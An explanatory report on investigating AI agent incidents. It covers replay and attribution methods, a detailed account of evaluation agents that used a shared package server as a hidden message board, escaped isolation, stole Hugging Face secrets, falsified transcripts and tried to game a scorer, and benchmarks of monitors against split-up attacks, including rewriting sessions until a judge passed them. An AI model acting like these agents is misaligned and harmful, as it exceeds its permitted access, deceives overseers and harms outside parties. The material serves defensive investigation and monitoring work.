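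Because of random sampling, a model can respond differently to identical input, so a single replay proves very little and weaker results are hard to interpret. Suppose the wrong transfer appeared in 3 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 without it. If the note had no effect, all three errors would still fall in the first group about 12% of the time. Zero errors in 20 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

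Replay also requires the same model. The provider may have withdrawn the version that made the transfer, and its successor's behaviour is poor evidence about the original. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access programmes so that investigators can use the same model version and runtime environment. The firm should ask the provider about such access at the start of the investigation, while the version may still be available.

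Outside systems change as well. By May the website may have replaced the guide, and Castle Vans may have changed its quote. An investigator can replay one step from the recorded inputs, but a replay of a whole session may reach a tool call that the original agent never made. The log has no result for that call, so someone has to simulate one, and the outcome of the replay then depends partly on the simulation.

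Removing one input at a time can also miss a cause. If session 40 had loaded both notes 88 and 131, the assistant could have found the wrong number in either. Removing each note separately would change nothing, so the investigator might wrongly rule out both. To avoid this, the investigator needs to remove all items containing the same value or instruction together.

### Separating an attack from a fault

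A wrong transfer can result from a malicious user, an injected instruction, a model pursuing an aim that nobody wanted, or an ordinary fault. The records and the replays can help to separate them:

| Explanation | What the records would show | What replay would show |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | The user's own messages ask for the harmful result or prepare for it | The harm continues without outside content and stops when the user's request changes |
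| Injected instruction | The instruction or value first appears in outside content, and the agent departs from the request after reading it | The harm stops without that content |
| Unwanted aim | Actions in unrelated tasks serve the same end, perhaps with false statements to hide them | The harm continues without a suspicious input and appears in varied situations |
| Ordinary fault | A misread value, a tool error or an unclear request explains the action | Errors vary, or they stop when someone corrects the faulty input |

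An attacker can make an incident appear to have a different cause. A dishonest employee could upload a document containing hidden instructions and blame a stranger for them, so the investigator needs to know who supplied the document as well as what it contained. Someone using a stolen password would look like a malicious user, and the difference might appear only in login records kept outside the agent.

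An unwanted aim in the model is the hardest cause to establish. A single harmful action with no obvious cause could be a random error, and the model's reasoning text alone isn't enough to tell. The investigator needs a pattern across several tasks, and should check whether a shared fault explains the pattern before attributing it to an aim. When the investigator replays a task, the model may also behave differently if the replay looks like a test.

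Some faults begin in training, so session logs cannot reveal their cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, even OpenAI found the cause hard to identify. The company concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. An investigator with only the conversation logs would have seen the flattery but not the changes behind it.

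For the van deposit, the owner's request was legitimate and the wrong account number came from the guide, so a random error is unlikely. But this doesn't prove that the website's author intended fraud. The organisers might have printed an old account number by mistake, and the assistant would have saved it in the same way. The firm needs evidence from the organisers and the bank to determine whether it was fraud or a mistake.

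### How accurately people and models find the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can do part of this work, using Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent responsible for it and 14.2% in naming the exact step.

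Those logs contained the agents' outputs without their full inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers can't reliably find the decisive step in at least 21% of the Who&When cases for this reason. In the paper's own set of 220 failed runs, a model that could search the full records found the right step in 30% of cases, but in only 19% without the inputs. Allowing it to replay parts of the run raised the figure from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain was small, but the method used replay only to check candidates the model had already proposed.

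Newer models do better on short logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When. Both found the step that caused the failure in 50.8% of the short logs, which average nine steps. On logs averaging 29 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 25.0% and Opus 5 to 35.7%. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs. If those are the sizes, a single long log changes a model's score by almost four points.

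Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, had a model build a dependency graph before choosing a step, much as a human investigator would. The best version scored 52.7% on Who&When, compared with 17.9% when the same model read the whole log and answered. It scored 80.3% on 300 logs from a newer dataset whose creators inserted the errors. But the model scored 69.7% on that dataset just by reading the log, so much of the higher score reflects easier cases.

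| Study and conditions | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng, Wu and colleagues, Opus 5, short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng, Wu and colleagues, Opus 5, long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
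| Deng and colleagues, inserted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The rows use different logs and test conditions, so they can't be ranked against each other. All the studies cover failed tasks, where the investigator at least knows that the answer was wrong. They don't test whether a model can trace a planted note from one session to another.

People find the task difficult too. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. Agreement between Chen and colleagues' own annotators was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

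Part of the disagreement is about responsibility. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error in the van case would probably be saving the note in session 3. Chen and colleagues assign a failure to a later check that should have caught the mistake but didn't. If the assistant was supposed to compare new account numbers with the supplier register, the decisive error would be in session 40. The firm's report should name both errors because both need fixing.

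*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) warns that injected content can also manipulate an investigating model into drawing the wrong edges when it builds a graph from a log. It proposes comparing that graph with a separate one to expose the manipulation. It is safer for ordinary software to build the edges from recorded IDs and hashes, while a model suggests which paths to read first and a person checks those paths.

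### Reporting what the evidence supports

A single confidence rating for the whole incident would hide the differences between its parts. The bank's record of the transfer is much stronger evidence than an inference about the website author's motives. The firm's report could therefore rate each finding separately, assuming that the session 3 replays also supported the explanation:

| Finding | Confidence | Basis | What could change it |
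|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sent £600 to the account ending 7306 | Almost certain | The gateway and bank logs agree | Evidence that someone altered both logs |
| Note 88 caused the choice of account | High | The number appears in no other input, and the replays differ clearly | Another input missing from the record |
| The guide caused the note | High | The number appears only in the guide, and the assistant doesn't save it when the sentence is absent | A second source in an unrecorded tool result |
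| No other payment used the number | Moderate | A forward trace and the bank's records found none, but two days of gateway logs are missing | A payment from another bank account |
| The website's author intended fraud | Unresolved | The firm's logs can't show intent | Evidence from the organisers, the bank or the police |

The report should also list the missing records and the explanations the investigator rejected, with the reason for each. It should include the versions and non-sensitive settings needed for a replay. Ezell and colleagues suggest circulating redacted logs more widely and giving investigators fuller records on request. In this case, an outside reader could follow the path from the guide to the transfer without seeing the rest of the firm's mail.

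## What logs showed and missed in real agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to exploit a known software weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended each agent to work alone without internet access. But the agents shared an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another, and used flaws in it to reach the internet.

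This incident is unusually well documented because there were three separate investigations. OpenAI and Hugging Face each published an account, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what outside researchers found while working inside OpenAI. The researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

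### When evidence existed and when anyone used it

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April (UTC), 82 days before the break-in. Later entries were harder to overlook than this single stray file.

| Event in the logs | When someone saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May: an agent leaves a message for others on the package server | Around 26 May | Nothing that OpenAI describes |
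| 26 June: agents gain administrator access to the server | 5 July, after an outage | Took the server offline the same day |
| 27 June: agents scan the research network | The same day, after an alert | Let the evaluation continue |
| 8 July: agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server | After an alert on 19 July | Stopped the evaluation and cut network access on 19 and 20 July |
| 11 July, 04:38: agents obtain secrets from a Hugging Face production machine | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
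| 19 July, 12:03: unusual identity requests in OpenAI's network | The same day, after an alert | Began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |

People at OpenAI saw the message board twice before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using it and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, the alert about the network scan led responders to an ExploitGym run. They correctly worked out that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the previous evening, but the responders did not discover this for another eight days.

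They found it only because the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and blocked the flaw. A rebuilt server was running on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant, so the finding of 27 June had evidently not reached them.

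The repair therefore closed one hole, but nobody watched for the behaviour to return. Agents wrote the first message on the rebuilt server at 16:01 on 8 July, about 60 hours before they obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face. Searching the server daily for notes between agents could have uncovered the new board before then.

The agents were still working more than two and a half hours after the alert that finally exposed them. At 14:43 on 19 July, they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys. OpenAI has since set time limits for responding to alerts from the software that monitors agents' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. If those limits had applied to this alert, staff would have paused the activity by 13:03, 100 minutes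 before the agents read the secrets.

### Where the 17,600 actions came from

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, refers to a "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. The company's later report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), traces the log to a system outside Hugging Face, in a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had taken over a code-testing system that another company's customer had left open to the public, and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions from them and matched these with its own platform's logs.

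The figure is therefore a count of recovered actions, many of which never touched Hugging Face. Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), puts the exact count at 17,613. The daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, add up to the same number. Of these actions, 4,914 (28%) date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had obtained any secrets from Hugging Face's production machines. The true number of actions is unknown because Hugging Face recovered only part of the agents' logs.

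The recovery was also lucky. If an attacker keeps no log, or deletes it before leaving, the victim has only the traces on its own machines.

Hugging Face's monitoring raised signals during the attack. According to the company's disclosure, a language model connected them and exposed the intrusion. noze adds that nobody prioritized the alerts highly enough or connected them while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the model connected the signals late. Much of the intrusion took place over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

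Some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable because the agents had encoded it. According to noze, a plain search found only a quarter of the secrets that turned up after decoding. An investigator who finds few known passwords in a plain search therefore can't conclude that few have leaked.

Decoding this material and sorting thousands of actions by hand would have taken days, so Hugging Face turned to language models. Safety filters on the commercial models blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This finished the work in hours and kept the stolen credentials inside the company. The researchers at OpenAI had the same problem until OpenAI gave them access to a model without the filters. A firm that expects to analyse attack logs with a model should choose and test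 one before an incident.

### The match that needed both companies

On 16 July, Hugging Face could describe much of what the attacker had done but did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that they described the same attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

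Stolen credentials linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

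The exchange was like reconciling a gateway's log with a bank's, except that the companies had no shared reference or routine for comparing records. Companies in this position can compare hashes of long, random credentials without sending the credentials themselves.

The security firm HiddenLayer (2026) also held a small independent record. It had noticed two public repositories where the agents were storing their working material. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) reports 544 objects, of which HiddenLayer's system retrieved 510. Their upload times span eight and a half hours from the afternoon of 11 July, a small part of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The record is useful because it covers the hours when the intrusion was spreading fastest, and because the copies and times came from a system that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face controlled.

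### What the actions did not explain

Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the solutions to the test. The agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions.

Wijk and colleagues also had the agents' reasoning and messages, and reached a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out a way to produce the answers to their tasks. But their reasoning shows they assumed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had obtained the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about that scorer. OpenAI wasn't running any such check.

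A download of a test dataset looks the same in an action log under either explanation, but the two explanations call for different fixes. Moving the solutions somewhere safer would not have removed the reason for the attack. Investigators could tell the explanations apart only because the transcripts included each agent's reasoning and the messages from other agents in its context.

Hugging Face's report of 27 July refers to a single agent, but Wijk and colleagues used the transcripts to count about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Many of them worked through the same outside base, so a log recovered from that base could easily make them look like a single agent.

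OpenAI found a likely contributing cause by comparing the board with its evaluation results. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with apparently impossible tasks had looked for other ways to pass. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its records.

### How the outside investigators worked

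The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample is good for studying known attackers, but it leaves out agents that used the message board for something else. For the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for any contact with the board. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts.

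The researchers also received 1.2 million entries from the package server. Most were fragments of files, and after reassembly the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers then traced messages to the agents that had written and read them.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the action times, and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Their charts of how the attack grew may therefore contain small errors. Recording a time with each action would have avoided the problem.

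To check for missing transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much finer estimate, because even if every message had matched, up to about 3% of all messages could still have come from agents outside the dataset, at 95% confidence.

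Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens. The researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation, and their reasons apply to any investigation that relies on models:

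- The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it submitted a malicious code change with a harmless description.
- About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

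These weaknesses affect the finding about motive more than findings about what agents posted, which anyone can check by looking up the messages. The finding about motive deserves less confidence because it depends on which passages the analysis agents selected and how they summarised them.

OpenAI set the terms of access. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The two sides agreed on how to describe the removals, and the researchers state that none were important to their conclusions except where noted. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 excerpts of original reasoning text, whereas the private version had more than 100. The researchers took no payment apart from the credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions,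 but they stand by their conclusions.

The agreement excluded the warnings in May, the events of 19 July and the quality of OpenAI's response. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why people who saw the message board let it continue.

### Transcripts that were partly false

Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The share may be somewhat higher, because the automated search missed at least one case that the researchers knew about. They found no large or subtle falsification, but could not rule it out.

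OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This appears to conflict with the researchers' finding. The two reports may refer to different attempts or different copies of the records, but neither explains the discrepancy.

A transcript from a machine the agent may have taken over needs support from another source, such as the log of the service that received the agent's call. A finding without that support deserves a lower confidence rating.

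The agents in these incidents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning text, and they often stated in it that they intended to mislead the scorer. Investigators could therefore use this text to identify which tool results to distrust. That may not hold for other models, or for agents that expect someone to read their reasoning.

The only copy of the message board was on a server that the agents had attacked. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, a day after agents again obtained administrator access. Wijk and colleagues found failed attempts to edit or delete messages but no successful ones in the transcripts they had, but none of those transcripts covered 19 July. Regularly copying the board to a separate machine would have shown whether anyone changed it that day.

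### Missing records and unused ones

According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the main lesson may be that companies lack visibility into agents' actions. This fits Hugging Face, which had to recover the attacker's commands from someone else's machine. It fits OpenAI less well, because most of OpenAI's failures involved records it already had.

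Records were also incomplete at OpenAI, where most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' machines had erased it. Hundreds of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they could not find out why. A closing record with the reason each session ended would have answered the question.

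Other records existed, but nobody read them in time. OpenAI was already using software to monitor agents' reasoning, but had concentrated on internal coding work and paid less attention to research and evaluation. After the incident, it reviewed millions of past runs and found evidence in the reasoning text from one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. As that training went on, agents had probed systems outside their task more often and become more likely to share data through channels OpenAI had not intended.

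OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it is OpenAI's own judgement, made after it knew what to look for, and the company does not say how many false alarms the same monitoring would raise.

The warnings of late May and 27 June involved a different failure. People had read the evidence and understood part of it, so more logging would not have helped. OpenAI needed a rule to stop the run when supposedly isolated agents communicated, and to keep it stopped until someone senior had reviewed it. It is now writing such rules, with severity levels and named people who can pause an evaluation.

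A firm reviewing its own incidents can tell these failures apart by asking when the relevant record was written, when someone first opened it, and when someone with the authority to act heard about it. If there was no record, the firm should change what it captures. If nobody opened the record, it needs better searches or alerts. If someone read the record long before anyone with authority heard about it, the firm needs a clearer rule about when to escalate.

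### From event to detection to notice

Notice can mean telling the affected party, the supplier of the faulty software or the public, so the delays need to specify which:

| Event | Time until detection | Time from detection to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server, 26 June | 9 days | 1 day, to the server's developer |
| Agents obtain Hugging Face's secrets, as seen by Hugging Face | About 2 days | 3 days, to the public |
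| The same event, as seen by OpenAI | 9 days | The same day to Hugging Face, 1 day to the public |

Hugging Face's detection time is based on the assumption that the company noticed the intrusion on 13 July, the day it cut off the agents. OpenAI had the more complete record but took longer to notice, because nobody was searching the test transcripts for an attack on an outside company.

Delays in other incidents range from an hour to several months. The UK AI Security Institute contained an incident during a cyber test within an hour. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November, and in July 2026 it disclosed breaches dating back to April. The portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and notification came 84 days later, on 10 September. We can't rank the organisations by these intervals,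 because one ends with containment and the others with disclosure or notification.

The longer delays matter most for retention. A firm that keeps full content for 30 days would have lost the records of 18 June before a notice arrived on 10 September. If it kept content for 100 days, it would still have had them, with 16 days left to place a legal hold.

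## Finding an attack spread over one user's sessions

A firm that keeps its records long enough to cover a slow attack still needs software that reads them together. The simplest attack to look for comes from one person with one account, like the employee who pieces together an organisation chart in six sessions, two weeks apart. All the evidence is under that account, so the software can sort the records by user and date. The hard part is deciding how much of each session the software should read and what it should store afterwards.

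Two small studies from 2026 provide most of the evidence. In April, Azarafrooz released CSTM-Bench, a benchmark for comparing detectors, and tested a judge that reads each session alone, a model that reads the whole log, and a model that reads a limited set of suspicious messages. In August, Isak and Dressman tested their own detector, Magnet, which keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained, against a single-session judge and a detector that reads a limited set of messages.

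### How the four detectors work

The single-session judge is a language model that checks whether one session breaks the agent's rules. The software runs it on each session separately and flags the user if any session fails. The judge would probably pass every question about the organisation chart.

The full-log reader receives all of the user's messages in one prompt, in date order, and gives one verdict on the whole history. The prompt contains every piece of the attack, mixed with everything else the user has asked. Keeping the verdict up to date means rereading the growing history after every session. For a user with 250 sessions of 8,000 tokens, this takes 251 million tokens in total, compared with 2 million for reading each session once. The full history of 2 million tokens also would not fit in the model that Azarafrooz used, which accepts 1 million.

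The bounded reader puts a filter in front of the same model. Azarafrooz's version works as follows:

1. A model reads the agent's written rules and makes up requests that comply with them. A second model turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The software calculates the average μ of these embeddings and their spread Σ.
2. When a user sends a message with embedding x, the software measures how unusual it is: s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).
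3. It subtracts a threshold τ, set so that about nine in ten of the compliant examples fall below it. The result is the message's weight, w(x) = max(0, s(x) − τ). The software stores the message only if the weight is above zero.
4. The store has 50 places. When it overflows, the software merges two similar entries and keeps the text of the heavier one for the reader.
5. The model reads the stored messages, with the heaviest first, and gives one verdict.

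The inventory relies on a list, written by experts, of the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a model reads the agent's outputs and marks which components they contained. The marks form a row of ones and zeros, and the software combines the rows with the logical operation OR, which gives a one wherever any session had a one. Suppose an attack has five components, and the rule flags anyone who has obtained three of them:

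| Session | Components in this session | Inventory so far | Number obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10000 | 10000 | 1 |
| 2 | 01000 | 11000 | 2 |
| 3 | 00000 | 11000 | 2 |
| 4 | 01000 | 11000 | 2 |
| 5 | 00010 | 11010 | 3, so the rule fires |

The harmless third session doesn't remove any components, and the fourth doesn't add one because the user already had that component. A reviewer can also check the alarm against the logged sessions, because it specifies that this user has obtained the first, second and fourth components.

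However, wrong marks also accumulate in the inventory. Suppose the model wrongly marks each component in one of every 500 harmless sessions. After 500 sessions, an honest user has a 63% chance of having any given component marked and, if the errors are independent, a 74% chance of having at least three marked. Each mark should therefore have a date and expire after a set time, although the inventory may then miss attacks spread over a longer period.

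### Three detectors on CSTM-Bench

CSTM-Bench has two versions, called splits, each with 26 attack scenarios and 28 benign ones. Half of the benign scenarios contain ordinary work, and the other half imitate the pattern of an attack, for example with a long run of approvals followed by one more request. All three detectors used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce their verdicts.

In the first split, at least one session in every attack looked suspicious to the single-session judge. Azarafrooz made the second, called the cross-session split, by disguising those sessions:

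1. The judge read all 629 sessions in the attack scenarios and flagged 113.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote the user's words in each flagged session so that the requests looked like authorised work. It had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses.
3. The judge read the new version. If it still flagged the session, the rewriter used the judge's criticism to try again, up to six times.

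The rewriter got 90 of the 113 sessions past the judge. The benign scenarios stayed the same in both splits.

| Detector | Attacks found, first split | Attacks found, cross-session split | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Bounded reader | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

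The judge's perfect score on the first split is less impressive because it also flagged 12 of the 28 benign scenarios. Its score fell to 14 of 26 on the cross-session split because Azarafrooz used a rewriter that kept revising a session until the judge passed it or the attempts ran out. In 12 scenarios, the judge then found nothing. (The paper sometimes gives this number as 14, but the judge still found 14 of 26, which leaves 12.) The result shows that an attacker with access to a judge's verdicts can get past it, but it doesn't estimate how often the judge would miss attacks by someone without that access.

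The full-log reader's fall is more informative because the rewriter never had access to that reader's verdicts. The reader found five of the 12 attacks that the judge could no longer detect, but missed six that the judge still caught. Azarafrooz attributes those six misses to dilution, in which a few suspicious sessions go unnoticed among many that appear authorised. Log length was not the cause, since even the largest log filled only 14.8% of the space available to the model.

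The bounded reader found the most attacks on the cross-session split, including the scenario most like the organisation chart, in which someone collects harmless-looking facts. The full-log reader missed that scenario in both splits. Five attacks escaped all three detectors, including one in which several agents colluded without saying so.

### Why the bounded reader's lead is uncertain

The cross-session split has only 26 attacks, so the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are wide, running from 54% to 86% for the bounded reader and from 32% to 68% for the full-log reader. Comparing the two readers on the same attacks is more useful. The bounded reader found seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed one that the full-log reader found. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

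The benchmark also never tested the memory limit. The attack scenarios contain 22 to 40 messages each and the store holds 50, so the software never merged anything. The lead must come from leaving out ordinary messages or from the different instructions the model received with the shorter input. Azarafrooz lists separating these effects as an open question. A user with thousands of messages would fill the store, and the detector might then lose part of the attack.

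The choice of models may also have helped the bounded reader. The rewriter worded messages to get past Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model the full-log reader used, but never tried to get past the OpenAI embedding model in the bounded reader's filter. An attacker who could test messages against that filter might learn to phrase them so that the filter never stored them. The detectors' prompts were first drafts, and all the conversations were synthetic.

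The results don't show that the bounded reader would have detected an attack before its final step, which CSTM-Bench is meant to measure, because this reader gave only one verdict on the stored messages, after the whole scenario had run. The benchmark's combined score is also misleading here. It puts the full-log reader ahead on both splits, partly because 30% of the score rewards a stable store of messages, and a reader without a store automatically gets the full 30%.

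### Magnet's inventory against a bounded set

Isak and Dressman built their test from their experiment on splitting harmful tasks. In that experiment, splitting a task across separate sessions succeeded twice as often, on average, as using a single prompt. A language model scored each attempt against a checklist, and an attempt counted as a success if it met at least half of the items.

They then compared three detectors, all using Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 336 scenarios. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

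| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session judge | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Bounded set of 20 messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Inventory (Magnet) | 95.5%, calculated from the other two | 75.0% | 84.0% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. If so, the judge found 75 attacks with 3 false alarms, the bounded set found 121 with 7, and the inventory found 126 with 6. The inventory would then have found only five more attacks than the bounded set, too few to establish that it is better. The advantage of combining sessions is much clearer, at 46 or more additional attacks found. However, a false-alarm rate that looks low in a balanced test could still overwhelm investigators with false alarms if real attacks are rare.

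The harmless scenarios came from real ChatGPT conversations and from failed attack attempts. Counting failed attempts as harmless suits the inventory, because an attacker who obtained nothing adds nothing to it. But this labelling penalises a detector for a false alarm when it correctly recognises the attacker's aim in a failed attempt.

The bounded set in this test is the closest thing to an independent check on Azarafrooz's result. It ranks messages by their similarity to descriptions of known attacks, while Azarafrooz's filter measures how far they stray from the agent's rules, so it is not an exact replication. But with another company's model and different data, the test still supports the basic finding that a few messages selected from several sessions can reveal attacks that a single-session judge misses. Isak and Dressman did not test a full-log reader, so their results are not evidence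 for the claim that a selection works better than the complete log.

Similarly, in an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), detectors that read one prompt at a time struggled to find misuse split across several prompts, while detectors that retained previous queries showed promise.

### Harmless sessions and repeated ones

In the Magnet paper's experiment, the F1 scores of all the detectors stayed fairly stable as Isak and Dressman added more harmless sessions to the attacks. This result doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the bounded set gets worse when harmless sessions surround the attack. Azarafrooz does report dilution, but it affected the full-log reader, which has no filter to remove ordinary messages.

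Repetition did more damage. An attacker could fill all 20 places in the bounded set with copies of one suspicious message and push out the rest of the attack. To test this, Isak and Dressman took 100 attacks and repeated the messages from one session up to 25 times:

| Copies of one session | Recall, bounded set | Recall, inventory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
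| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The bounded set held up well until 15 copies, then lost much of its recall. In theory, copies should not affect the inventory, because repeating an input to OR doesn't change the result. The smaller changes in the inventory's recall probably come from the model that marks the components, which may process longer or repeated text differently. Removing near-identical messages before ranking could prevent much of the bounded set's loss of recall, but Isak and Dressman did not test that.

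The evidence for the inventory covers only two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary devices, both of which were on the expert-written list. An attack that nobody has broken down into components would leave no marks in the inventory. Isak and Dressman compare the list to antivirus signatures, which work well on known threats but do not recognise new ones. Someone who switches accounts also starts with an empty inventory. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that detectors with memory have done well in tests where they could see the whole history that the attacker was drawing on.

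### How much history a monitor needs

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work. In some transcripts, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests within a single run. The monitors were allowed to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. The main results use Google's Gemma 4 as the monitoring model.

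A monitor that read only the agent's current message found 78% of the split-up attacks. One that read the whole history and rated the agent's latest action found 94%. A third design, in which one model copied relevant quotations from the history and a second model scored them, found 93%. Reading the history clearly helped, but selecting parts of it made little difference to the number of attacks found. This is only weak evidence against the idea that shorter input is always better, because a single run contains much less irrelevant material than a year of someone's sessions.

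Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first alarm. They counted the alarm as well timed if it came after the agent's first harmful step and before the attacker's goal was completed. The quotation method's first alarm was well timed in only 50% of the split-up attacks, the best result of any monitor, and most of the other alarms came too early. An early alarm is a serious problem if it stops the agent, but less so if it only suspends deletion of the user's records, so a firm could use a lower threshold for preserving evidence than for blocking someone.

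The same paper describes a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues, in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a codebase. The agent still evaded monitors that were given more history. Only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. This result is consistent with the argument for storing selected evidence between sessions, although the attacker was the agent and not its user.

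### Tracking intent or capability

Azarafrooz disagrees with Isak and Dressman about whether to monitor prompts or results. This is also a choice between tracking a user's intent and tracking capability, meaning the components the user has obtained. The CSTM-Bench detectors read users' messages, whereas Magnet reads only the agent's outputs.

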